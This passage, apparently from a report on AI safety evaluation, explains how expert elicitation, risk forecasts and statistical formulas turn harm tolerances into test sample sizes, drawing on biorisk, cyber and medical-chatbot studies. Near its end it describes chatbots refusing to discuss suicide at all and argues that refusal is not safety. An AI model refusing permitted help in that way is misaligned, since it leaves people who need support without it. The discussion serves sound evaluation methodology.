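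Relative margins can mislead in the other direction. A 30% increase means 7.5 extra events a year per 1,000 patients with heart disease, but only 1.5 in a healthier group whose usual rate is 5 per 1,000. Patients and regulators can judge much more easily whether a margin is acceptable if the team states it both as a ratio and as a number of additional people harmed.

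## Asking experts for a threshold: forecasts of AI-enabled biological and cyber risk

The FDA's advisers could look up how often patients with diabetes have heart attacks. Nobody has a comparable record for epidemics or large cyberattacks caused with AI's help, so researchers ask experts for numerical estimates. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting these estimates, and nuclear engineers have long used it for accidents too rare for records to show how often they happen.

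### Forecasts and tolerances

An expert can give two kinds of number. A *forecast* is how likely a harm is, such as the chance of an epidemic if AI systems can guide beginners through laboratory work. It is a factual claim, and events can provide evidence against it. A *tolerance* is how much of the harm is acceptable. This is a value judgment, and a virologist is no more entitled to make it than anyone else who might catch the disease. The two are easy to confuse, as they are when researchers seek opinions for medical trials.

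Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) write in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that setting a tolerance requires deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these. Forecasts do not settle those questions. Two people could both put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic at 1%, yet one might find that intolerable and the other might accept it because of AI's benefits.

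Setting a harm threshold for a test requires a number for how much harm is too much (the tolerance) and a numerical forecast that connects that harm to something evaluators can measure.

### How a panel produces a number

When people give a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time, they usually make it too narrow (overconfidence). Their estimates also shift towards the first figure they see (anchoring) and, in meetings, towards the views of the most senior or most talkative person. Researchers have developed several procedures to limit these errors.

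The Delphi method dates from work at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Each expert answers alone, then a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and everyone answers again. The rounds continue until the answers settle or the organisers reach a preset limit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the method with 272 experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists several later procedures that built on the same principles.

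The *IDEA protocol* (short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a shorter variant. Each expert studies the evidence and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The experts then discuss one another's answers, mainly to share evidence and check that they understood the question the same way. They answer again in private, and the organisers combine the results mathematically. The organisers can use the stated confidence to convert everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. If an expert's best guess is 14, with 60% confidence in a range of 10 to 20, the organisers can approximate a 90% range by moving each end 1.5 times as far from the best guess, which gives 8 to 23.

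In the *Sheffield framework*, or SHELF, a group of experts works towards a single answer. They read a shared dossier of evidence and practise on an unrelated question. Each expert then privately estimates the quantity's plausible limits, median and quartiles. A facilitator fits a probability curve to each expert's judgements and shows the curves to the group. After discussing their differences, the experts agree on one curve, which should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

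Roger Cooke's *classical model* weights experts by their performance. Besides the questions of interest, experts answer ten or more calibration questions to which only the organisers know the answers. For each one they give a low value, a median and a high value, meant as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If an expert judges uncertainty well, 5% of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45% between the low value and the median, 45% between the median and the high value, and 5% above it. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would match those shares at least this badly by chance:

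score = P( χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ) )

Here N is the number of calibration questions, sᵢ are the shares of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals, pᵢ are the ideal shares, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. With 20 questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62. An expert with 5 in each interval, whose 90% ranges contained the truth only half the time, scores 0.00014. The organisers calculate each expert's weight by multiplying this score by a second one that is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

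| Procedure | Overconfidence | Anchoring | Group pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Experts see how widely others differ | The first answer is private, but the summary can become an anchor | Answers are anonymous |
| IDEA | Experts give a range and rate their own confidence in it | Experts consider the extremes before the best guess | Final answers are private, and nobody has to agree |
| SHELF | Training, and limits before the median | Experts consider the extremes first | A facilitator manages the discussion, but the group must agree |
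| Classical model | Calibration questions measure it | Poor calibration may reveal it | Experts can answer separately |

The evidence for these procedures is favourable but limited. Rowe and Wright's 1999 review found that Delphi beat a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, lost in 2 and tied in 2. Delphi also beat ordinary meetings, but had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. For IDEA, Hanea and colleagues found in 2016 that discussion improved the accuracy of experts' answers. Colson and Cooke re-analysed 33 applications of the classical model in 2017, setting the weights with some calibration questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 on a score that combined accuracy with the narrowness of the ranges. The advantage came from the narrower ranges that performance weights produced, since equal weights were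 better calibrated on the held-out questions. SHELF is harder to check this way, because nobody can rerun a group's discussion with different weights.

### Forecasting an epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. Respondents estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how that probability would change if AI systems reached particular capabilities. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives these medians for the experts.

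| Condition | Median annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

These figures cannot be checked against events soon, because by the clean-result formula it would take 199 years without such an epidemic to rule out an annual risk of 1.5%. But the institute got a partial check from a follow-up survey that asked forecasters to predict the result of a laboratory trial already under way. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report answers from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete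 the trial's core tasks, and about 5% did. Virologists had the highest median, at 40%, and superforecasters the lowest, at 16%, though the groups were so small that chance could explain much of the difference.

The same 77 people disagreed widely about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, which seems to agree with the first survey, but a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, so the upper quartile was 200 times the lower.

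Parry and colleagues also analyzed separately the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial best, which resembles Cooke's approach with those 15 weighted one and everyone else zero. Their median forecast for the outbreak was 0.18%, and their upper quartile was still more than 70 times their lower quartile. Selecting for skill at predicting a laboratory trial therefore did little to reduce the disagreement about epidemics. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The overall median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed considerably. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, so some of the narrowing may reflect group pressure rather than the evidence.

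The two surveys' forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Most participants in the first thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast then implied a risk of 1.5%. The second survey began later that year, with the condition already met, and its median was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the panels differed and the second survey used a slightly broader definition that included economic damage, but it suggests caution about conditional forecasts. Many of the experts may have overestimated how much passing the virology test would raise the risk in practice.

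Another estimate comes from *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that combines historical cases with expert judgement. It considers AI that helps science graduates plan an attack and raises by 10 percentage points the share who can make a virus as complex as influenza. The report estimates that this would increase the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0% and add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the extra probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends as much on the assumed size of the epidemic as on its likelihood.

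### Turning a forecast into a limit

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use a risk tolerance to help choose a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which extra precautions become necessary. The experts' median forecast of annual epidemic risk is 0.3% without any condition and 1.25% if half of non-experts can make influenza virus. If a government tolerates a risk of 0.5%, and we assume that risk rises in a straight line between those two points, it reaches the limit when roughly 10% of non-experts can make the virus. For a forecaster whose figures were 0.005% and 0.02%, the risk would never reach the limit.

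The choice of unit also matters. Koessler and colleagues cite British nuclear rules under which a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A rise in epidemic risk from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year, or about 1 in 7 million for each of the world's 8 billion people, which is within the broadly acceptable range. GovAI's 12,000 deaths work out at about 1 in 670,000, just outside that range. But a limit on individual risk doesn't reflect how many people die at once. A government that especially wants to avoid catastrophes needs a separate limit for them, and it can't get that limit from any forecasting method.

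### Forecasting cyberattacks

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to connect AI test scores to the damage attackers could do. Its first attempt covered a single step of an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told experts that a criminal group has a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. They then described five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty from a test called Cybench. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with an AI system that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

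Seven of the 20 people invited answered every question. The researchers excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The remaining answers implied a 30–35% chance of success with the AI models of late 2024, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

The experts followed the IDEA protocol, working in two groups and giving individual answers before and after discussion. On the fourth puzzle, three experts in one group moved from 55%, 40% and 60% to 60%, 55% and 60%, and two in the other group moved from 35% and 32% to 33% each. After discussion, the experts within each group disagreed less, but the gap between the groups' averages had grown from 18 percentage points to 25. One group had concluded that solving such puzzles would greatly help unskilled criminals, and the other that real malware is much messier than a puzzle. With only one group, the researchers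 would have seen close agreement and could have mistaken it for accuracy.

The 25% starting figure may also have acted as an anchor. Several answers to the easier puzzles were barely above it, including 25.1% and 25.5%. The experts who gave them may instead have believed that AI added almost nothing, and the study's design gives no way to tell which. Some experts said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had encouraged them to raise their estimates each time.

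SaferAI then extended the method to whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different attacks, each covering the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they do. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part in two rounds of estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. A full set was 50 estimates per expert in each round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability.

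The experts agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more about quantities as the hypothetical AI became more capable. To check for overconfidence, the researchers tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for some experts but only 0.08 for others, so some of the outliers were no less confident than those near the average. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

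For all nine scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give estimates as five different specialists. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In the one scenario that both Claude and the human experts estimated, the increase in total risk based on the humans' estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on Claude's. Estimated risk was higher with 2025 AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

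Small errors grow when a model multiplies many factors. If an expert is 20% too high on each of ten factors, the product is about six times too high. The alternative is to ask the expert for the total directly, which leaves them to combine the factors mentally. Halstead and Righetti (2026) used both methods in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which covers self-spreading programs that destroy or encrypt data. In the summer of 2025, they surveyed 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters in partnership with the Forecasting Research Institute. They gave respondents a 16-page briefing but left out their own estimates to avoid anchoring.

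The survey asked how likely it was that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the most powerful kind of exploit within three months. The median expert answered 41% and the median superforecaster 15%. These answers were about 3.5 and 3 times their estimates without the improvement in AI, which implies baseline estimates of roughly 12% and 5%. Halstead and Righetti estimate that one worm, NotPetya in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage. One such event in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025 is a rate of about 6% a year, which gives some support to the lower baseline.

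The two groups therefore agreed that this capability would roughly triple the risk, but their estimates of the risk itself differed by a factor of almost three. It would be easier for them to apply a shared limit on the increase relative to today than one on the absolute probability. By splitting the risk into parts, the researchers also found that opinions differed most about how willing governments are to release such worms and how capable mid-level criminals are, which a direct question about the total would not have shown.

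The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was much better at writing exploits than earlier systems. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the extra cyber harm that a model at the level of Mythos Preview could enable. It repeats the calculation for existing harm of between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, so the assumed baseline alone varies tenfold.

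### From tolerated harms to test cases

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often a dangerous sequence of events begins, the probability that it runs to the end, and the size of the resulting harm. Evaluators can run this calculation backwards to turn a risk tolerance into a testable limit.

Suppose people ask a chatbot 500,000 times a month whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the body responsible for the decision will tolerate at most 5 serious poisonings a month as a result. The harm limit is then 5 in 500,000, or 1 in 100,000 conversations. Each test case is one such conversation, and graders score whether the reply is dangerously wrong.

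A dangerous reply does not always hurt someone, since the user may ignore it or check with a pharmacist. If experts forecast that one bad reply in ten leads to a serious harm, the chatbot can give ten bad replies for every harm tolerated. The limit on bad replies is therefore 1 in 10,000, or 50 a month. By the clean-result formula, the evaluators need 29,956 conversations without a bad reply to show that the rate is below that limit. In general, with T harms tolerated among N conversations and a probability q that a bad reply leads to harm:

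reply limit = T / (N × q), and cases needed ≈ 3 × N × q / T

The following table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Limit on bad replies | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| One bad reply in 100 leads to harm | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Half of bad replies lead to harm | 1 in 50,000 | about 149,800 |
| Only 1 harm a month is tolerable | 1 in 50,000 | about 149,800 |
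| Conversations double to 1 million a month | 1 in 20,000 | about 59,900 |
| More than 5 harms in no more than 1 month in 20 | about 1 in 19,100 | about 57,300 |

Raising q from one bad reply in 100 to half of them changes the sample size fiftyfold, so the experts' forecast of q deserves as much scrutiny as the tolerance. Evaluators could also study q directly, for example by asking pharmacists how often they catch such mistakes. The row for doubled traffic shows that a system can pass its test and later exceed the tolerance only because more people use it.

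The last row concerns whether "at most 5" limits the average number of harms a month or the number in almost every month. A chatbot exactly at the original limit averages 5 harms a month and would by chance cause more than 5 in about 38% of months. For such months to be rare, the average has to be about 2.6, and the test has to be almost twice as large.

The number of relevant conversations is also an estimate. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. They take the frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 4.9% of hateful ones. Hateful requests were also almost three times as common, so the expected number of failures in use was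 about six times as high. Evaluators who applied the same reply limit to both categories would tolerate different amounts of exposure.

### When experts give different limits

Suppose the body responsible for the chatbot asks three experts for the highest acceptable rate of bad replies, and they answer 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Testing against each limit separately would require 299, 2,995 and 29,956 cases with no bad replies. The table shows several ways to combine the three answers. Its last column assumes that there are 500,000 conversations a month and that one bad reply in ten causes harm.

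| Method | Combined limit | Clean cases needed | Harms a month at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the three rates | 1 in 270 | 809 | 185 |
| Take the median | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 |
| Average 100, 1,000 and 10,000 | 1 in 3,700 | 11,083 | 14 |
| Take the strictest | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5 |

Two of the methods average the same answers, but one needs almost 14 times as many cases as the other because an average of rates depends mostly on the loosest answer, while an average of "one in" numbers depends mostly on the strictest. The average rate is also a poor compromise in practice. A chatbot that gives a bad reply in 1 conversation in 1,000, ten times the strictest expert's limit, would pass the 809-case test based on that average 45% of the time.

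Before combining anything, the organisers should ask each expert how many harms a month they would accept and how often they think a bad reply leads to harm. If all three would accept 5 harms a month, but believe that 1 bad reply in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 respectively leads to harm, the formula gives the limits they named. They then disagree only about a fact, and IDEA or the classical model can help with that. If the organisers give the three forecasts equal weight, the average probability of harm is 3.7%. A limit of 1 in 3,700 keeps the expected number of harms at 5, so the test needs 11,083 cases. Nearly all of that average comes from the expert who said 1 in 10, so the organisers should examine that expert's reasons first.

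Alternatively, the experts might agree that one bad reply in ten causes harm but be willing to accept different numbers of harms a month, such as 500, 50 and 5. Performance weights can't help here, because there are no calibration questions with known right answers about how many poisonings are acceptable. The median has some appeal as a kind of vote, and an expert can't shift it by exaggerating an already extreme answer. But it ignores how strongly the minority objects, so the result would be the same if the strictest expert had said 1 in 10 million. Taking the strictest answer gives every member a veto, and the limit tends to tighten as the panel grows, because someone with an extreme view is more likely to be on it.

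Someone with the authority to set the tolerance has to make that choice, and a later section covers who that might be. The evaluators can help by reporting results against every limit. After 2,995 clean cases, the chatbot has met the limits of two of the three experts. The decision-maker can then consider whether the third expert's concern justifies testing another 26,961 cases, or whether to release the chatbot to only a tenth of its users. At the same rate of bad replies, the smaller release would cut the expected harms from 50 a month to 5.

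## Medical and mental-health chatbots: harm defined by clinicians, samples set by habit

Doctors and patients already ask chatbots for medical advice, so evaluators can examine actual answers instead of forecasting what might go wrong. In most published studies, clinicians decide what counts as a harmful answer, often in great detail, but rarely how many are too many. The number of test cases tends to come from a textbook convention, a rule of thumb or the time reviewers had available. A test case can be one patient, one question with its answer, or a whole conversation, depending on the study.

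### Harm by action and harm by omission

A medical answer can harm a patient through what it recommends or what it leaves out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) that scores both kinds of harm. They started with 100 written consultations, ten from each of ten specialties, in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist about a real patient. They changed enough details to protect the patients' identities and compiled 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take in these cases, such as ordering a urine test or prescribing a particular antibiotic. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9.

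A rating of 9 means the doctor should take the action and leaving it out could cause severe harm, while a rating of 1 means taking it could cause severe harm. Ratings of 8 and 2 stand for moderate harm, 7 and 3 for mild harm, and 4 to 6 for actions the doctor could either take or leave out. An AI grader then matched each system's advice to the rated actions. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as a harm of commission.

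Wu and colleagues focused on 20 general-purpose models and four tools that search the medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, the advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a test for dangerous recommendations alone would have missed most of them. The rates come from these cases and a strict grader, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of injury in real clinics.

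They also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. It got 37%, worse than every system they evaluated. Doing nothing is a useful comparison where patients wait months for a specialist, but it is a low bar for a doctor who could phone one. Neither comparison settles whether 2.9% is acceptable.

The physicians defined the levels of harm but did not set their weights. The benchmark's overall score counts a moderate error as 8 mild ones and a severe error as 24. The researchers chose these weights by searching for values that kept the ranking of models stable. A stable ranking is useful for comparing models, but it is not evidence that a patient would accept three moderate harms to avoid one severe one. The physicians who rated the actions could have judged that trade-off too.

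The benchmark is also smaller than it looks. Its 1,100 tasks are the 100 original cases plus ten variants of each, with details changed in ways that should not affect the advice. A system that gets one version wrong tends to get the others wrong. Wu and colleagues put the correlation between versions of the same case at 0.5 to 0.85. The usual formula for the effective sample size is:

effective sample size = total cases / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

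Here m is the number of versions of each case and r is the correlation between them. With 11 versions, the 1,100 tasks carry as much information as 183 independent cases if r is 0.5, or 116 if r is 0.85. If a system made no severe errors on the whole benchmark, the clean-result formula would show only that its severe-error rate was below about 1.6% or 2.6%, respectively. For a single specialty, ten clean cases would leave an upper bound of 26%. Wu and colleagues account for the correlation in their confidence intervals, but readers who see "1,100 tasks" may overlook it.

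### A trial that could detect a halving

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) recorded actual patient outcomes, whereas benchmarks score possible ones, in a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya. The clinics rely on clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often have no doctor to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without an AI system that read their notes during the consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

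The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in.

The planners sized the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. This is the same comparison as the hospital's two dosage systems, so it needs about 2,300 patients per group. The planners multiplied the sample by 1.5 because patients of the same officer resemble one another. Allowing for 10% of patients to drop out brings the total to about 7,700, and the trial aimed for 9,000. The published article does not name who chose the 50% reduction or give a reason for it.

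Halving the failure rate is a large effect to expect from an on-screen prompt, and a much smaller benefit might have been worth having. The AI cost about 4 cents per patient, so each prevented failure would cost $8 in computing if the AI prevented 5 failures per 1,000 patients, and $40 if it prevented 1. Staff time and software would add to that, but a clinic seems to have little reason to turn down a smaller reduction. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% under the same assumptions would have taken about 36,000 patients.

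The trial found treatment failure in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with an uncertainty range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A small benefit is therefore possible, but a large benefit or a large increase in treatment failure is unlikely.

The trial was much less informative about the worst outcomes. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other died or went to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an upper bound of 1.94, so the data cannot exclude a near doubling of the odds. A diabetes drug with that upper bound would have failed even the FDA's provisional limit of 1.8. Agweyu and colleagues call the AI assistance safe in their abstract, but add in their discussion that finding no difference is not evidence of equal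 safety. They cite simulations in which a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of AI advice. They rated 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 plainly so, a total of 42, or 4.2%. All 1,000 came from consultations in which the AI had raised a red alert, meaning it had classified the case as critical. The 4.2% figure therefore does not apply to its advice in general, since its advice on routine cases could be better or worse.

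Whether bad advice reaches the patient depends on the officer. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision was unjustified in 716 cases. It rated only 82 pieces of advice as neutral or unsafe, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions involved advice that the panel considered safe. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a human in the loop will accept good advice and stop bad advice, as designers of such tools often do.

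### A "clinically meaningful" effect from a textbook

The Kenyan planners at least stated their target in patients, whereas Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) stated theirs as a standardised effect size in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*. The researchers, most of them at the digital health company Sword Health, tested a safety layer for chatbots that talk with people in distress. The layer looks for signs that a user may harm themselves or someone else, checks whether the risk is real, and gives the chatbot instructions for responding.

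Clinicians shaped almost everything about how the study measured harm. Five licensed psychologists read simulated conversations without knowing whether the safety layer was on. They marked each message that showed a risk and judged whether the chatbot's response was proper, too weak, too strong or missing. A proper response was proportionate to the danger and included suitable questions and crisis resources.

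For the sample size, the researchers took a Cohen's h of 0.20 as the "minimum clinically meaningful effect". Cohen's h measures the gap between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₂ − 2 arcsin √p₁

The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where observed rates vary less by chance, so detecting a given h takes about the same sample size whatever the starting rate. An h of 0.20 is a small effect by Cohen's convention, and Areias and colleagues give no clinical reason for choosing it. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, they calculated that each chatbot needed 197 conversations containing a risk. The simplest formula, (1.96 + 0.84)² divided by 0.20², gives about 196.2, which rounds up to 197.

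Using the same value of h at every starting rate is convenient, but it is a weakness in a clinical threshold because that value means very different things to patients depending on the starting rate.

| Proper responses at the start | Improvement equal to h = 0.20 | Deterioration equal to h = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | to 59.9% | to 40.1% |
| 90% | to 95.2% | to 83.2% |
| 99% | to 100.0% | to 96.0% |

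From 50%, the smallest effect that counts is 10 percentage points. From 90% it is 5 points, and from 99% it is 1 point, which means eliminating every failure. The last column is more worrying because it shows that a chatbot that starts with 1 failure in 100 could go on to fail nearly 4 times in 100 before the change counted as "clinically meaningful". That would be a nearly fourfold increase in mishandled crises, while the FDA's advisers were concerned about a 30% increase in heart attacks.

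The researchers' approach is defensible because they had no pilot data on how often either version would respond properly, and using h let them plan without it. The choice also made little difference to their main result. The safety layer raised the estimated share of proper responses from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. These are effects of roughly 0.6 and 1.3 on the h scale, which a study of this size would be very unlikely to miss.

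The threshold would matter for the next version of the layer. A deterioration of h = 0.20 from 88.5% is a fall of 7 points. OpenAI has reported that about 1.2 million people a week tell ChatGPT of a suicide plan or intent. If each had one such conversation, a 7-point fall would mean about 85,000 more mishandled conversations a week. The psychologists could have said how large a fall they would tolerate. Minimal important differences serve this purpose elsewhere in medicine. If they had said 2 points, an unpaired comparison would need about 4,300 conversations per version.

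The study compared the same simulated patients with the layer on and off, so the 197 also depends on an assumption about how often the two versions receive different verdicts, which h does not measure. For a rise from 50% to 60%, 197 pairs are enough if the verdicts differ on about a quarter of the conversations. If the verdicts are unrelated, the study needs about 395 pairs.

### Rules of thumb

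Evaluators can use a standard minimum instead of calculating a sample size. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for applicants to a $5 million research grant programme, suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex tests with several turns of conversation and at least 1,000 for simpler tests with a single question and answer. It calls these numbers a rough guide and says the ideal size depends on the test.

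If no harm occurs during testing, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.3% after 1,000 questions and 3% after 100 conversations. Conversations are the more realistic test, since a crisis can build up gradually in them, but they give the looser bound here. A chatbot that mishandled 1 in 100 crisis conversations would have a 37% chance of showing no failures in a test of 100.

The gap between the two minimums is partly justified, because a conversation contains many answers. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic fails a model on a whole simulated conversation if any reply is inappropriate. If each conversation had 20 replies and failures were independent from one reply to the next, 100 clean conversations would count as 2,000 clean replies and put the failure rate per reply below 0.15%. Replies in the same conversation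 are related, so the 100 conversations provide as much information as somewhere between 100 and 2,000 independent replies.

Minimums like these are also useful because many evaluations fall below them. Of two studies described later, one used 60 single questions and the other used 90 conversations. The word "distinct" also stops a team from counting rewordings, so the 1,100 tasks in NOHARM would count as 100. When a harm is common, 100 conversations are enough. If a chatbot fails to ask half of its at-risk users whether they are safe, 100 conversations will measure that failure rate to within about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that the chatbot has a problem. Clinicians' time is also expensive. The five psychologists in the Sword Health study produced 2,346 ratings, and a minimum that only large companies could afford would discourage the independent research that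 the grants pay for.

A rule of thumb works less well as a standard for release, because it sets the same sample size whatever the harm. Mild dependence on a chatbot gets the same 100 conversations as suicide. Under the guidance, teams should include cases at several levels of severity and give results for each level. But if a team divides 100 conversations evenly among four levels, finding no failures in the 25 conversations at the most severe level still leaves an upper bound of 11% on the failure rate there.

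Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) covers safety tests in general, but one of its examples is a user who asks for the right dose of a drug. It describes a safety evaluation as a measure of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm and how severe that harm would be. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company recommends that subject experts define an appropriate response and that technical researchers decide how to sample and score responses. It also tells developers to report their statistical uncertainty.

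That last recommendation makes up for some of the weakness of a fixed minimum. If a developer reports "no failures in 100 conversations, so a failure rate below 3%", a psychiatrist can object that 3% is far too high. Reporting only that the test met the recommended size would give the psychiatrist no failure rate to judge.

Both documents also warn against treating refusal as safety. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide at all would never give dangerous advice about it, but it would leave people who need help without it. Evaluations of mental-health chatbots therefore need a limit on harmful answers and a limit on unhelpful refusals, each tested on its own sample.

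### When a study finds no difference

Some studies set their sample size by how much reviewers can read. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 60 questions about painful nerve damage from diabetes. They defined harm carefully, counting an answer as unsafe only if it had a specific and plausible route to delayed care, misuse of a medicine or product, preventable injury or some other change in what the patient did. Vagueness or a factual error alone was not enough. Four doctors and a nurse, all working in pain medicine, applied the definition without being told which chatbot had written each answer.

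They judged 28 of the 300 answers unsafe, and the researchers later reviewed these and classed six as major errors. One major error was advice to soak a foot in warm water when the patient has lost feeling in it and could be scalded without noticing. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for ChatGPT to 15% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. A test for differences among the five chatbots gave a p-value of 0.347, well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

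Three of 60 answers is 5%, and nine is 15%. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from slightly below zero to about 21 points, so the data are consistent with both equal safety and a very large gap. If the true rates were 5% and 15%, a comparison with 60 questions per chatbot would detect the difference only about 45% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 140 questions per chatbot. If the researchers pick out the largest of the ten possible gaps between five chatbots, a standard correction for ten comparisons raises that number to about 240.

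Showing that two chatbots are about equally safe takes even more questions. Suppose clinicians said a difference of less than 5 percentage points would not affect which chatbot they recommended. If both chatbots really gave unsafe answers 9.3% of the time, the average in this study, a test would need about 580 questions per chatbot to have an 80% chance of showing that they differed by less than 5 points.

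Gu and colleagues avoid this mistake by saying that their study was exploratory and that failing to detect a difference does not establish equal safety. They explain that they chose the number of questions to cover the clinical topics and keep the review feasible, because no generally accepted formula exists for the number of prompts in such studies. They are only partly right, because the formulas for comparing two rates apply to chatbots as well as to drugs. The field lacks an agreed difference to put into those formulas, and pain specialists are better placed than statisticians to supply one.

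### Harms that the grader misses

The calculations so far assume that every harmful answer is recognised as harmful. But when there are thousands of conversations, developers usually have another AI model grade them, and it misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones.

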